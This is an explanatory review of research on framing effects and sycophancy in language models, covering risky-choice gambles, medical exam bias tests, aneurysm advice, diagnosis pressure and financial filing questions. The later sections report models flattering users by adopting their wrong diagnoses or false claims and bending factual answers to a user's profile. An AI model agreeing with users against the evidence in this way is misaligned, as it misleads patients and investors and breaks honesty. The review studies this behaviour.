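Ge and colleagues tested 20 models, including early checkpoints of some open ones, and paid 360 people in the United States to make the same choices. The reasoning models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved as conversational models. All of them faced three pairs of options:

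| Option A | Option B | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The chooser wins these amounts in the gain version and loses them in the loss version. The researchers also varied the order of the options, whether the model had to explain its choice, and whether it read the odds or a list of past payoffs. Each model answered 324 questions ten times.

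The reasoning models chose much like an ideal chooser who always picks the option with the best average result. Their choices correlated with that chooser's at between 0.86 and 1, compared with less than 0.5 for the conversational models and 0.14 for people. The conversational models did not closely match people's choices either. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest of the leading models, with a correlation of 0.42.

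To measure the effect of the frame, Ge and colleagues calculated a score called frame consistency. Let *g* be the share choosing option A in the gain version and *l* the share choosing it in the loss version. Frame consistency is 1 minus the average of |*g* − (1 − *l*)|. The formula expects a chooser to switch options between the versions, because the option with the higher average is the better one to win but the worse one to lose. Here is how it scores five imaginary choosers on the second pair:

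| Chooser | *g* | *l* | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best average | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Takes the sure gain, gambles on the loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes the option listed first (here A) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss gets a perfect consistency score, even though this reversal is the usual human pattern from prospect theory. A cautious person who avoids risk in both versions gets the lowest score, although that preference is coherent. The formula also gives a high score to a group whose members are evenly split. This scoring may explain why people's choices appeared much more frame-consistent than those of conversational models, a result that surprised the researchers.

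Some of the apparent sensitivity to framing in conversational models may be sensitivity to the order of the options. These models often changed their choice when the order changed, and a model that always picks the first option scores zero on frame consistency if both versions list the options in the same order.

Winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are also different outcomes, so the study doesn't test framing in the strict sense. Its reasoning models reliably chose the option with the better average result whether money was won or lost, but they might still answer differently about the $600,000 reserve fund under its two wordings.

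### Training in mathematical reasoning

Ge and colleagues compared three pairs of open models, each made up of a conversational version and a reasoning-trained version of the same size and family. They fitted a form of prospect theory to each model's choices. Its parameter β measures how reliably a model picks the option it values more. Choices are nearly random when β is near 0, and the fitting capped β at 1,000.

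| Model family | Conversational: gains | Conversational: losses | Reasoning: gains | Reasoning: losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3-30B | 56 | 0.01 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 215 | 121 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The two conversational Qwen models were fairly reliable with gains, but their choices about losses were random under the fitted model. The reasoning versions were reliable with both gains and losses. The exact values are uncertain because several are at the limits of the allowed range, but the direction of the difference is the same in all three pairs. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups.

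The reasoning versions also work through a problem before they answer, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of what they learned in training from the effect of reasoning through each question. Running the same model with reasoning on and off would separate the two.

Asking a conversational model to show its reasoning did not have the same effect. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the best average, but asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also tested step-by-step prompts on four small open models. All four models' preference for an option because of its position became stronger, and Qwen 3 8B's preference also changed direction.

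The Olmo pair suggests that later training can undo some of the benefit. Its developers built the conversational version from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version. That checkpoint already had a β of 1,000 for gains and 509 for losses, and these fell to 309 and 130 after the first round of conversational tuning. Training after pretraining can therefore greatly change how a model handles risk, even though swapping one instruction dataset for another made little difference in the 2025 study by Itzhak and colleagues.

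### Exam questions with a misleading remark

Reasoning helps less consistently in medicine. Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*, created BiasMedQA by taking 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam and adding a sentence to each that pointed to a wrong answer. To imitate recency bias, for example, they told the model that it had recently given this answer as the diagnosis for a patient with similar symptoms. To imitate frequency bias, they told it that doctors most often give this diagnosis in such cases.

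All six of the original models became less accurate. GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the unaltered questions correctly and lost about 5 points on average. Its largest loss, 14 points, came from a sentence saying that most colleagues favored the wrong answer. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 23.9% with the same sentence.

*LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* repeated the test with ordinary and reasoning versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. The reasoning versions did better on the exam, with odds of a correct answer 4.0 times those of the ordinary version for Llama and 3.6 times for Qwen. But reasoning did not consistently prevent bias in either model, and in Llama it increased the effect of the recency and frequency sentences.

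The reasoning version of Llama may still be the better choice for biased questions. The study gives an odds ratio of 0.5 for recency bias. If this figure multiplies the overall advantage of 4.0, as is usual in this kind of regression, the reasoning version still had about twice the odds of answering correctly than the version without reasoning when the misleading sentence was present (4.0 × 0.5). The sentence reduced its accuracy more, but its accuracy was higher to begin with.

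Reasoning helped more in other medical studies. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* simulated patients whose biases made models less accurate. Pairing a conversational model with a reasoning model restored most of the lost accuracy. In *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios*, one reasoning model avoided six of ten biases, though its answers were nearly uniform.

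BiasMedQA adds a claim to a medical question, whereas a frame changes only the wording. If the claim is that doctors most often diagnose a certain disease in similar cases, and it is true, a model has some reason to consider that disease. BiasMedQA tests whether a model gives a weak or false clue too much weight. A longer chain of reasoning may give the clue more chances to influence the answer.

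### Why gambles and advice may differ

FrameBench-HPS is still the most relevant evidence on reasoning models and equivalent wording, and its reasoning models did no better as a group. Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote out long reasoning before answering, had the lowest rate of category changes, but that was still 21.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was tested in both studies, was among the steady models in the gambles but not among them in the main FrameBench-HPS test.

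One possible explanation is that a model can solve the gambles by calculation but not the requests for advice. This is an inference from comparing the two studies, and neither tested it. The gambles include every payoff and probability, so a model can calculate which option has the higher average payoff. Users in FrameBench-HPS give a probability but don't say how good success would be, how bad failure would be or how much risk is acceptable.

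Suppose that success brings a benefit *G*, failure costs *L*, and the probability of success is *p*. Acting is better than doing nothing on average if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or

*G* > *L*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

In the startup scenario, the user is considering an $8,000 investment with a 60% chance of success. If failure means losing all of it, the investment is worthwhile on average only if success brings a profit of more than $5,333. With a 20% chance of success, the profit would have to exceed $32,000. The user mentions no profit, so the model must either assume one or answer "uncertain". If the wording "a 40% chance that it will not" leads the model to assume a larger loss or a smaller profit, its advice can change even though the probability is the same.

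Other evidence fits this explanation. When Ge and colleagues replaced the stated odds with lists of past payoffs, which made the averages harder to work out, even the reasoning models chose the option with the best average less often. The shift was small in GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but large in nearly all the open reasoning models. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on decisions governed by fixed rules, and adding an emotional story did not change the outcome in any of the nine scenarios. The paper concludes that reasoning did not alter the models' sensitivity to the story, so the fixed rules may have mattered more than the reasoning.

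Missing information can't fully explain the sensitivity to framing, though. A model that detected the omission could answer "uncertain" under both wordings, and its advice would be consistent. The wording must also affect whether the model detects the omission or what it assumes about the missing information.

The results may also differ for other reasons. Ge and colleagues changed wins into losses, while *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* restated one probability, so a model could do well on one test and badly on the other without contradiction. The gambles also required an answer of A or B, so answers could not shift to "uncertain". The amount of reasoning may have differed too. The FrameBench-HPS researchers report no reasoning setting and limited GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 1,500 tokens per answer. But Ge and colleagues set a lower limit of 1,024, so the limit alone is unlikely to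 explain the difference.

An experiment could test the explanation by adding the missing values to the FrameBench-HPS scenarios. In the startup question, the user would say that success brings a profit of $10,000, that failure loses the full $8,000, and that only the average result matters. The gain and loss versions would both include this text and differ only in the probability sentence. Each model would answer the original and expanded questions several times, with its reasoning step on and off.

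If the explanation is right, reasoning should reduce category changes much more in the expanded questions than in the original ones. If the added values reduce these changes just as much with reasoning switched off, calculation is not the reason. The extra detail might instead make the wording matter less, as the information cards seemed to do in the reserve fund test.

The experiment should also include questions in which acting and not acting have the same average result. With a 60% chance of success and $8,000 at stake, the averages are equal when the profit is about $5,333. Calculating the averages can't settle such a question, just as it can't settle the original disease problem. If a reasoning model gives consistent advice only because it calculates, it should become sensitive to the wording again when the averages are equal.

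## Is a changed recommendation always a mistake?

The studies described so far mostly treat a change of advice between equivalent wordings as a fault because, under the principle of invariance, wording alone shouldn't change a preference. A good recommendation depends on what might happen, how likely it is and what the person wants. Changing "a 60% chance that it will work" to "a 40% chance that it will not" alters none of these, so a rational adviser should give the same advice for both. Some psychologists and philosophers dispute this principle for people, and their objections apply to only some of the results from language models.

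### The case for giving the same advice

Suppose two patients with the same condition, risks and wishes ask a chatbot about the same treatment. One copies the success rate from a hospital's website, and the other copies the corresponding failure rate from a leaflet. If the chatbot leaves the question open for the first patient but advises the second against treatment, the second may go without it because of the leaflet's wording. That wording isn't a good reason to treat equal cases differently. Neither patient is likely to discover the difference, since each sees only one answer.

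Being cautious about gains and bold about losses can also cost money. In Tversky and Kahneman's two money questions, most people chose a sure gain of $240 over a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and most chose a 75% chance of losing $1,000 over a sure loss of $750. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The two rejected options together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. An adviser whose attitude to risk changed with the wording could lead a client into the same sort of loss, although this example isn't itself a framing effect.

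In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) accept that choices can be harmful in combination, but doubt that the finely balanced cases where this happens are common outside the laboratory. Their main argument is that invariance, the principle that equivalent wordings should lead to the same choice, depends on two assumptions that often fail: that the wording gives the listener no information relevant to the choice, and that the chooser's values are precise enough to rank the options.

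### What a choice of words can reveal

"The cup is half full" and "the cup is half empty" are logically equivalent, because each is true whenever the other is. But speakers don't choose between them at random. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant to their decision from which frame the speaker chose. They use the term information leakage for cases where the listener can learn something relevant, and a listener who ignores that information may be making a mistake.

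*Framing effects and rationality* describes an experiment by Sher and McKenzie in which people rolled a six-sided die six times and reported the result. Some dice had one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black came up three times, 83% of the people whose die had one black side reported the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention the color that had come up more often than expected.

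A listener can use this habit to work out which die the speaker rolled. If both dice are equally likely, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the die has one black side is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%, after hearing "black three times out of six". After hearing "white three times out of six", which describes the same result, the chance is 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%.

In the same way, a doctor who says "15% die" instead of "85% survive" may be hinting that the death rate is high for this kind of treatment. Giuliani and colleagues cite an analysis of real cancer consultations in which physicians' choice of survival or mortality wording varied with the treatment they were proposing and seemed to influence patients' decisions.

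Inferences of this kind can produce a framing effect on their own. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Leong and others in which people valued a basketball player who "made 40% of shots" more highly than one who "missed 60%". People who read "made" also gave lower guesses of how often a typical player scores. The researchers then gave other people both figures for the player and one of these guesses. The guesses alone reproduced the difference in ratings. In a second experiment, people who knew a lot about basketball showed a much smaller effect, presumably because they already knew how often a typical player scores, but the wording of a medical treatment affected them as much as it affected everyone else.

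Many people think a patient should pay attention to a doctor's wording. McKenzie and colleagues asked participants whether it would be a mistake for a patient to be influenced by whether the doctor said "80% cured" or "20% remain sick". A pie chart showed that the two were equivalent. Just over half said being influenced would be in the patient's interest, and reading arguments for either view made no significant difference.

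A user who tells a chatbot that a treatment has "a 40% chance it will not work" may be expressing worry. A good adviser would then ask what failure would mean for this person, such as months of side effects or a missed chance to try something else, and let the reply shape the recommendation. But the user may instead have copied the phrase from a leaflet, in which case it would be little evidence of how they feel. A good adviser would then mention the 60% chance of success and give the same advice as if the user had cited that figure instead. One sentence isn't enough to tell these users apart, so the chatbot should state both chances and ask what matters to the user rather than give a firmer "no".

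The chatbot's position also differs from that of a patient listening to a doctor. The doctor knows more about the treatment than the patient does, so the doctor's wording can reveal something about the treatment. A user's wording is more likely to reveal something about the user. If the model already has the failure rate of similar treatments, the user's phrase adds little information, as with the basketball experts. A user's worry is a good reason for an adviser to change the questions it asks and the points it explains, but a poor reason to raise its estimate of the treatment's risk.

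A listener can also notice a hint and decide not to follow it. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "Girls do just as well as boys at math", which implicitly make boys the standard. Among 1,593 participants, those better at detecting such implications were more likely to adopt them. But when the sentences involved a stereotype, the effect was weaker in participants who recognized that the sentences had influenced them. A model could likewise detect that a user sounds worried without treating the worry as evidence against the treatment.

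### When "200" means "at least 200"

Another objection is that readers may understand the numbers differently from the researchers. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, reports a 2014 experiment that moved the disease problem to a war zone with 600 people at risk. After choosing, participants said how they had understood the number in the sure option, which was either "200" saved or "400" dead. Of the participants, 64% took it to mean "at least" that many, 30% "exactly" that many and 6% "at most" that many.

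Saving at least 200 people is better than letting at least 400 die, so people who read the numbers as "at least" had a good reason to like the sure option more in the gain frame. The framing effect appeared only among these people. When Mandel spelled out both halves of the sure option ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), the share who read the numbers this way fell to 24%, and the framing effect disappeared.

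If the "at least" reading causes the effect, adding "exactly" should remove it. In a separate experiment, Mandel found a framing gap of 32 points with the original wording (58% against 26%) and 16 points with "exactly" (59% against 43%). He had only about 38 people in each group, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong effect with "exactly" included. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who also uses "exactly" when he runs the test in class, got 63% against 25% from 250 students over two years.

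Describing both options completely doesn't always remove the framing effect, although most earlier studies found that it did. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested many combinations of full and partial descriptions on 1,697 American adults and found an effect even when both descriptions were complete. DeKay concludes from the research as a whole that ambiguity in one option may be enough to produce a framing effect but does not seem to be necessary.

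*Rationalising Framing Effects* adds a philosophical reply, arguing that people should read a number as a minimum only if it means that in context. A misreading may explain a person's choice without making it a good one.

If the percentages in the treatment example are read as "at least", then "a 40% chance it will not work" means a success rate of 60% or less, and "a 60% chance that it will" means 60% or more. Advice could reasonably differ between the two. A worried user might mean the figure this way, as in "40%, if not worse". But if the number came from a leaflet, it is probably an estimate from a trial, and "about 40%" is the more natural reading. An adviser can check by saying that about 60 in 100 patients benefit and 40 do not, and asking whether that is what the user meant.

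### When the user's values don't settle the question

Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If they are exactly indifferent, the smallest improvement to one option should make them prefer it. McKenzie and colleagues argue that people's values are often too vague to produce complete preferences, and that rationality doesn't require more precise values.

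Suppose a patient considers one point of pain relief worth somewhere between two and three points of convenience. A treatment that offers one point less relief and one point more convenience than the current one is clearly worse. If it offers one point less relief but 2.5 points more convenience, the patient's values don't determine which is better, and a slight improvement to either treatment wouldn't change that. The patient could then accept the new treatment under one description and refuse it under another without either choice being a mistake.

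Values can also conflict. McKenzie and colleagues use Sartre's story of a student who felt a duty both to leave home to fight the Nazis and to stay with his mother. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that in such cases it can be rational to value the same act differently under different descriptions. The student can describe leaving as both "serving my country" and "abandoning my mother", and each description brings out real reasons. Bermúdez holds that a rational person can take up both points of view and compare them. He doesn't use this argument to defend simple risky-choice framing effects such as the one in the disease problem.

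The treatment question can contain a conflict of this sort. "It may not work" draws attention to the months a patient could lose, and "it may work" to the relief the patient could gain. An adviser with the flexibility that Bermúdez describes would raise both, so the worried user would also hear about the possible relief, and the user with the leaflet would also hear about the months that could be lost. A model that answers only from the point of view suggested by the prompt lacks this flexibility, even if its answer is defensible from that point of view.

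### Which results the objections can explain

Information leakage may account for part of the effect in FrameBench-HPS. The user supplies the probability sentence, and the health question doesn't name the treatment, so a model can't check the figure. The researchers assigned the wordings, so a wording revealed nothing about the user in the test. Nothing in a single prompt indicated this, however, and a model may have responded as it would to an ordinary user. Whether that response is reasonable depends on whether real users who mention the chance of failure differ from those who mention the chance of success. None of the studies discussed here measured this.

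Missing user preferences are a weaker excuse for the FrameBench-HPS results, though *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* accepts that advice may reasonably vary without them. The models could answer "uncertain", the natural answer when the user's preferences are unknown. The most common change was from "uncertain" to "no", which a lack of information about the user doesn't support. Missing preferences also can't explain why the less favorable answer nearly always went with the loss wording.

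GPT-4's large framing gap on lung cancer surgery is harder to justify. Survival and mortality statistics normally report counts from a group of patients, so there is little reason to read a figure as "at least" that many. Either treatment could suit some patients, because the choice is between avoiding immediate death and living longer. But an adviser who sees that the choice depends on the patient's values should tell the patient so, whichever statistics it receives. Leakage could justify a small shift if death figures are a sign that an operation is unusually dangerous, but 63 points is a very large shift for such weak evidence.

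In the reserve fund study, the "at least" reading could explain some of the gaps when models read only the scenario, which describes the safe option incompletely. It doesn't fit GPT-4o-mini's 66-point gap with four cards, because with four cards the model had usually read both what the safe option keeps and what it loses.

Leakage doesn't explain the reserve fund results well either. Both options are framed the same way, so a leakage explanation would have to show why describing both as gains hints that the safe one is better. Sher and McKenzie found some suggestive evidence with the disease problem. They gave people full descriptions of the programs and asked them to describe them to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But both groups tended to describe the gamble by its good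 and bad outcomes together, so we can't tell from the experiment what a listener should infer when a speaker describes both options as gains. McKenzie and colleagues still consider the role of leakage in risky choices unproven.

### Consistent advice can still be wrong

A framing test measures whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are good for the user. Suppose the $8,000 startup investment, with its 60% chance of success, would bring a profit of only $3,000 if it succeeded. The profit would have to be about $5,333 to break even on average, so a user who cares about the average result would do better not to invest. A model that recommends investing under both wordings passes the test but gives this user bad advice. A model that answers "uncertain" under the gain wording and "no" under the loss wording fails the test, even though it never recommends investing.

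Inconsistency limits how often a model can be right. If every question has exactly one correct answer, a model that answers the two frames differently is wrong at least once. A model that changes category in a share *c* of its pairs must therefore be wrong in at least *c*/2 of its answers. At the 32.4% rate in FrameBench-HPS, that minimum would be 16.2%. A model that never changes category could still be wrong every time. The calculation fails if both answers are acceptable, which McKenzie and colleagues say often happens when values are vague.

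FrameBench-HPS doesn't state the startup's profit, so the question has no single correct answer. Someone who expects to make $20,000 and can spare the money has good reason to invest, but someone who needs the money for next year's rent does not. "Uncertain" is a good answer to both wordings, especially if the model explains what it would need to know. Once the user has said that the profit is $3,000 and that only the average result matters, answering "uncertain" to both wordings is consistent but unhelpful, because the correct answer to both is "no".

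## Do models follow the slant of the person asking?

When people ask a chatbot for advice about a risk, they also ask leading questions, mention fears and name the diagnosis or investment they already favor. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe or want. Training on human feedback may encourage it, since people often prefer answers that agree with them.

A sycophantic answer can make users too sure of a belief they already hold. Suppose a patient suspects she has a disease and puts the chance at 50%, and a chatbot agrees that she has it. If the chatbot agrees with 90% of patients who are right and 5% of those who are wrong, her confidence should rise to about 95% (0.90 / (0.90 + 0.05)). If it agrees with 30% of those who are wrong, her confidence should rise only to 75%. A patient who doesn't know how readily the chatbot agrees may become 95% confident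 when she should be only 75% confident.

An adviser shouldn't ignore everything a user adds, though. Whether the startup investment was worthwhile on average depended on the chance of success, the possible profit and the possible loss. A user's preferences can be a good reason to weigh the profit and the loss differently, because a loss is worse for someone who dreads it. An opinion without evidence is a poor reason to change the estimated chance of success, and leading wording is no reason to change any of the three.

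### "Does it work?" and "Does it not work?"

*This Treatment Works, Right?* tested leading questions in April 2026. The researchers took medical treatments from Cochrane reviews, which summarize the trials on a treatment, and wrote positive and negative versions of each question, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Of the 6,614 pairs, 5,888 were in technical language and 726 in plain language. Eight models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered both versions and were given the same trial abstracts each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each answer by whether it described the outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain with the treatment.

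To measure chance variation, the researchers also asked the positive question twice. For technical questions, the two answers agreed in 76.1% of cases, compared with 71.5% when one question was positive and the other negative. For plain-language questions, the figures were 75.5% and 71.9%. Changing the slant of the question therefore reduced agreement by 4 or 5 percentage points, while repeating the same question produced conflicting answers about 24% of the time.

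The drop was larger in four-turn conversations, from 78.4% to 70.7%. The user asked how effective (or ineffective) the treatment was, mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, and then suggested a conclusion: "This means I should get X, that's safe right?" In the last turn, the user thanked the model for recommending the treatment, or for discouraging it, whatever the model had said. The gap generally widened as the conversation went on, except with GPT-5.1 and HuatuoGPT-o1 8B, one of the two medical models.

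Some of the pairs are not equivalent. "My doctor says X will work" and "My doctor says X won't work" report different opinions. But the researchers measured how the answers described the trials, and a doctor's opinion doesn't change the trial results. A more serious limit is that the agreement rates show that answers to the two questions differed more often, but not that the negative question led to the more negative answer. The researchers also didn't ask the negative question twice. If answers to it vary more from run to run, chance explains part of the drop in agreement.

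### Fear of treatment and fear of rupture

Treating a brain aneurysm to keep it from bursting carries its own risks, so the decision to treat is often close. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested whether a patient's fear changes the advice in 67 real cases. Each case had four versions: a clinician's description, the same facts in the patient's voice, and two that added to the patient's account a fear of treatment or a fear of leaving the aneurysm untreated. Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro each answered every version five times, for a total of 4,020 runs, and the researchers used the majority answer.

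The table shows the number of cases, out of 67, in which each model recommended treatment. The number in brackets is how many cases got no definite recommendation. The hospital's specialists had recommended treatment in 18 cases.

| Version | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician's description | 23 (0) | 29 (0) | 32 (0) |
| Patient, no fear stated | 24 (4) | 29 (0) | 21 (4) |
| Patient fears treatment | 15 (13) | 29 (1) | 24 (1) |
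| Patient fears leaving it untreated | 19 (7) | 32 (0) | 20 (6) |

A model that followed the patient's slant would recommend treatment less often to patients who feared it and more often to patients who feared a rupture. Compared with the neutral patient version, only Claude recommended treatment less often to the first group, and only ChatGPT recommended it more often to the second. ChatGPT's increase was three cases, which is too few to rule out chance. Claude went from recommending treatment to giving no definite recommendation in ten cases and never made the opposite change. It didn't switch to advising observation.

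Gemini's answers changed most when the question was written in the patient's voice, even without any mention of fear. It switched from treatment to observation in seven cases and stopped giving a definite recommendation in another four, which brought its total close to the specialists' 18. Gemini and ChatGPT also moved from clipping (open surgery) to coiling (reaching the aneurysm through a blood vessel).

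The researchers then checked whether each change made a model's answer match the specialists' choice of observation, coiling or clipping. They left out cases without a definite recommendation.

| Change in the prompt | Claude: toward / away | ChatGPT: toward / away | Gemini: toward / away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of treatment added | None toward | 6 / 5 | None toward |
| Fear of leaving it untreated added | 2 / 0 | 2 / 5 | 0 / 3 |

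Across both fears and all three models, 10 changes went toward the specialists' decision and 18 went away from it. Switching from the clinician's voice to the patient's had produced 20 changes toward it and 18 away. This is weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that fear moves models away from expert opinion. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 18 would occur by chance nearly one time in five. They also counted a change as "away" whenever the new answer differed from the specialists', even if the old answer did too. Between 78% and 97% of the definite recommendations didn't change.

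The researchers criticize Claude's reluctance to commit as a kind of risk aversion that leaves anxious patients without guidance. That seems too harsh when the decision is so close. Fear of an operation is partly a preference, and a good adviser might wait to make a recommendation until the patient says how much risk of rupture they would accept to avoid surgery. Whether Claude's answers helped depends on whether they explained this, and the counts don't show that.

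Gemini's tone changed more than its advice did. It opened with empathy in 85% of answers to patients who feared a rupture and 40% of answers to those who feared treatment. Its answers to the first group also had the highest density of confident words in the study, so an anxious patient may find them especially persuasive.

Irrelevant details other than fear can also affect a model's advice. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered parts of patients' messages that had no clinical relevance and found that models' treatment recommendations changed in ways that reduced the care patients would receive.

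### Patients who have already chosen a diagnosis

A patient who insists on a diagnosis puts more pressure on a model than one who is only afraid. In June 2026, *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* used GPT-4o-mini to simulate such patients in 1,273 cases from the US medical licensing exam. The biased patient believed a plausible wrong answer and emphasized the facts that seemed to support it, but still mentioned the contrary facts with less emphasis. After three rounds of conversation, the tested model chose one of four answers.

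The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns show results for two remedies: telling the model to consider all relevant medical aspects, and letting o1-mini, a reasoning model, make the final decision.

| Model | Unbiased patient | Biased patient | Biased, with instruction | Biased, o1-mini decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 75.5 |
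| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 54.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 25.0 | 29.6 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 39.8 | 65.8 |

The models' accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points when the patient believed a wrong diagnosis. GPT-3.5 did no better than random guessing, and 81% of its errors matched the patient's diagnosis, so it agreed with a mistaken patient in about 61% of consultations. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in about 16%. The researchers note that only a third of errors would match the patient's belief if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong answers, but that benchmark is too low because they chose the most tempting wrong answer as the patient's belief.

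The instruction to consider everything raised the accuracy of all six models, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points. A warning to look out for the patient's bias was less reliable, changing accuracy by −2.5 to +7.8 points, as was an instruction to separate facts from opinions step by step, which changed it by −7.0 to +2.5 points. Lowering the temperature didn't help either, and it lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B's accuracy by another 13.3 points.

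Letting o1-mini make the decision raised scores by 10 to 39 points for every model except GPT-4o, but much of the gain came from o1-mini being better at the exam rather than from less bias. With an unbiased patient, it also raised GPT-3.5's score from 64.0% to 78.5%. When o1-mini made the decision for both kinds of patient, the biased one still lowered scores by 5.5 to 14.8 points. For GPT-4o, the drop grew from 8.5 points to 12.4.

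When o1-mini held the conversation itself, its score fell by only 2.1 points with the biased patient. The transcript is a likely reason for the difference, because another model had already chosen the questions and perhaps encouraged the patient's theory, and o1-mini couldn't ask anything further. A reasoning model brought in at the end may be too late to correct this.

These models are old, but newer ones also shift toward the user's view. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, tested nine models in October, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning switched off. Each model read a full case and ranked five possible diagnoses. A simulated patient then repeated a belief for three turns without mentioning any new symptom, so there was no medical reason to change the ranking.

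The models nevertheless adopted the patient's wrong diagnosis as their first choice in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was a close alternative to the correct one. For close alternatives, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Some patients claimed to have diseases that the researchers had made up, such as "Avernex syndrome". Gemma 3 27B accepted these in half of the conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8% and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

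When patients expressed doubt without naming a disease, the models changed their first choice in 65.0% of conversations on average, often to something nobody had suggested. A test that counts only agreement with the patient would miss these changes. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely accepted the patient's view, yet it changed its first choice in 41.5% of conversations about close alternatives. Its accuracy on the exam cases fell by about 12 points, as did Claude Sonnet 5's. Medical training helped somewhat. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, changed its first choice in 48.3% of these conversations, compared with 79.2% for the original.

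Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found much lower rates when users made false claims about established medical facts. They put 500 questions to five open models in 1.2 million trials. The models accepted the false claim in 2.53% of trials when it was in the opening question, and in 6.99% when the user raised it after the model had answered correctly. In the second situation, the odds that a model accepted the claim were 2.62 times as high for a user who claimed to be a physician as for a layperson.

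Citing several fake sources raised the acceptance rate from 1.99% to 3.08% in an opening question, but lowered it from 8.69% to 5.67% after a first answer. The models' written reasoning examined the sources more closely when they had already given an answer, which may explain the difference. Putting the correct answer in the system prompt only reduced how often models gave in after a first answer from 7.80% to 6.30%.

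The rates in the diagnosis study may have been so much higher because diagnosing a case leaves more room for doubt than answering a question of established fact, or because the patients objected three times instead of once. Ping and colleagues also found that acceptance varied more between questions than between models, so rates from two different sets of questions are weak evidence of which models are more sycophantic.

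### Investors with opinions

Financial models can also get a plain fact wrong to suit the user. Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Agreement*, asked eight models questions about company filings, which have correct answers. The researchers, who work at the AI company Writer, then either objected to the model's answer, proposed a wrong answer, or supplied a profile of the user whose beliefs and past behavior favored a wrong answer. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the models:

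| Model | No pressure | User objects | User proposes a wrong answer | Profile favors a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 91 | 87 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89 | 83 | 69 | 55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 71 | 71 | 24 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79 | 72 | 66 | 32 |

Open disagreement didn't lower GPT-5.2's accuracy, but the same pressure lowered it by 38 points when it came from a profile. All eight models stayed at 80% accuracy or higher when the profile contained only neutral personal details, so the drop came from the profile's slant rather than its length. A company's revenue doesn't depend on what an investor likes, so these answers are errors, and users would often have no way to notice them. Only 26% of GPT-5.2's answers mentioned the profile's influence. When another model first removed the slanted material, accuracy recovered to 67% for GPT-5.2 and 61% for Gemini 3 Pro.

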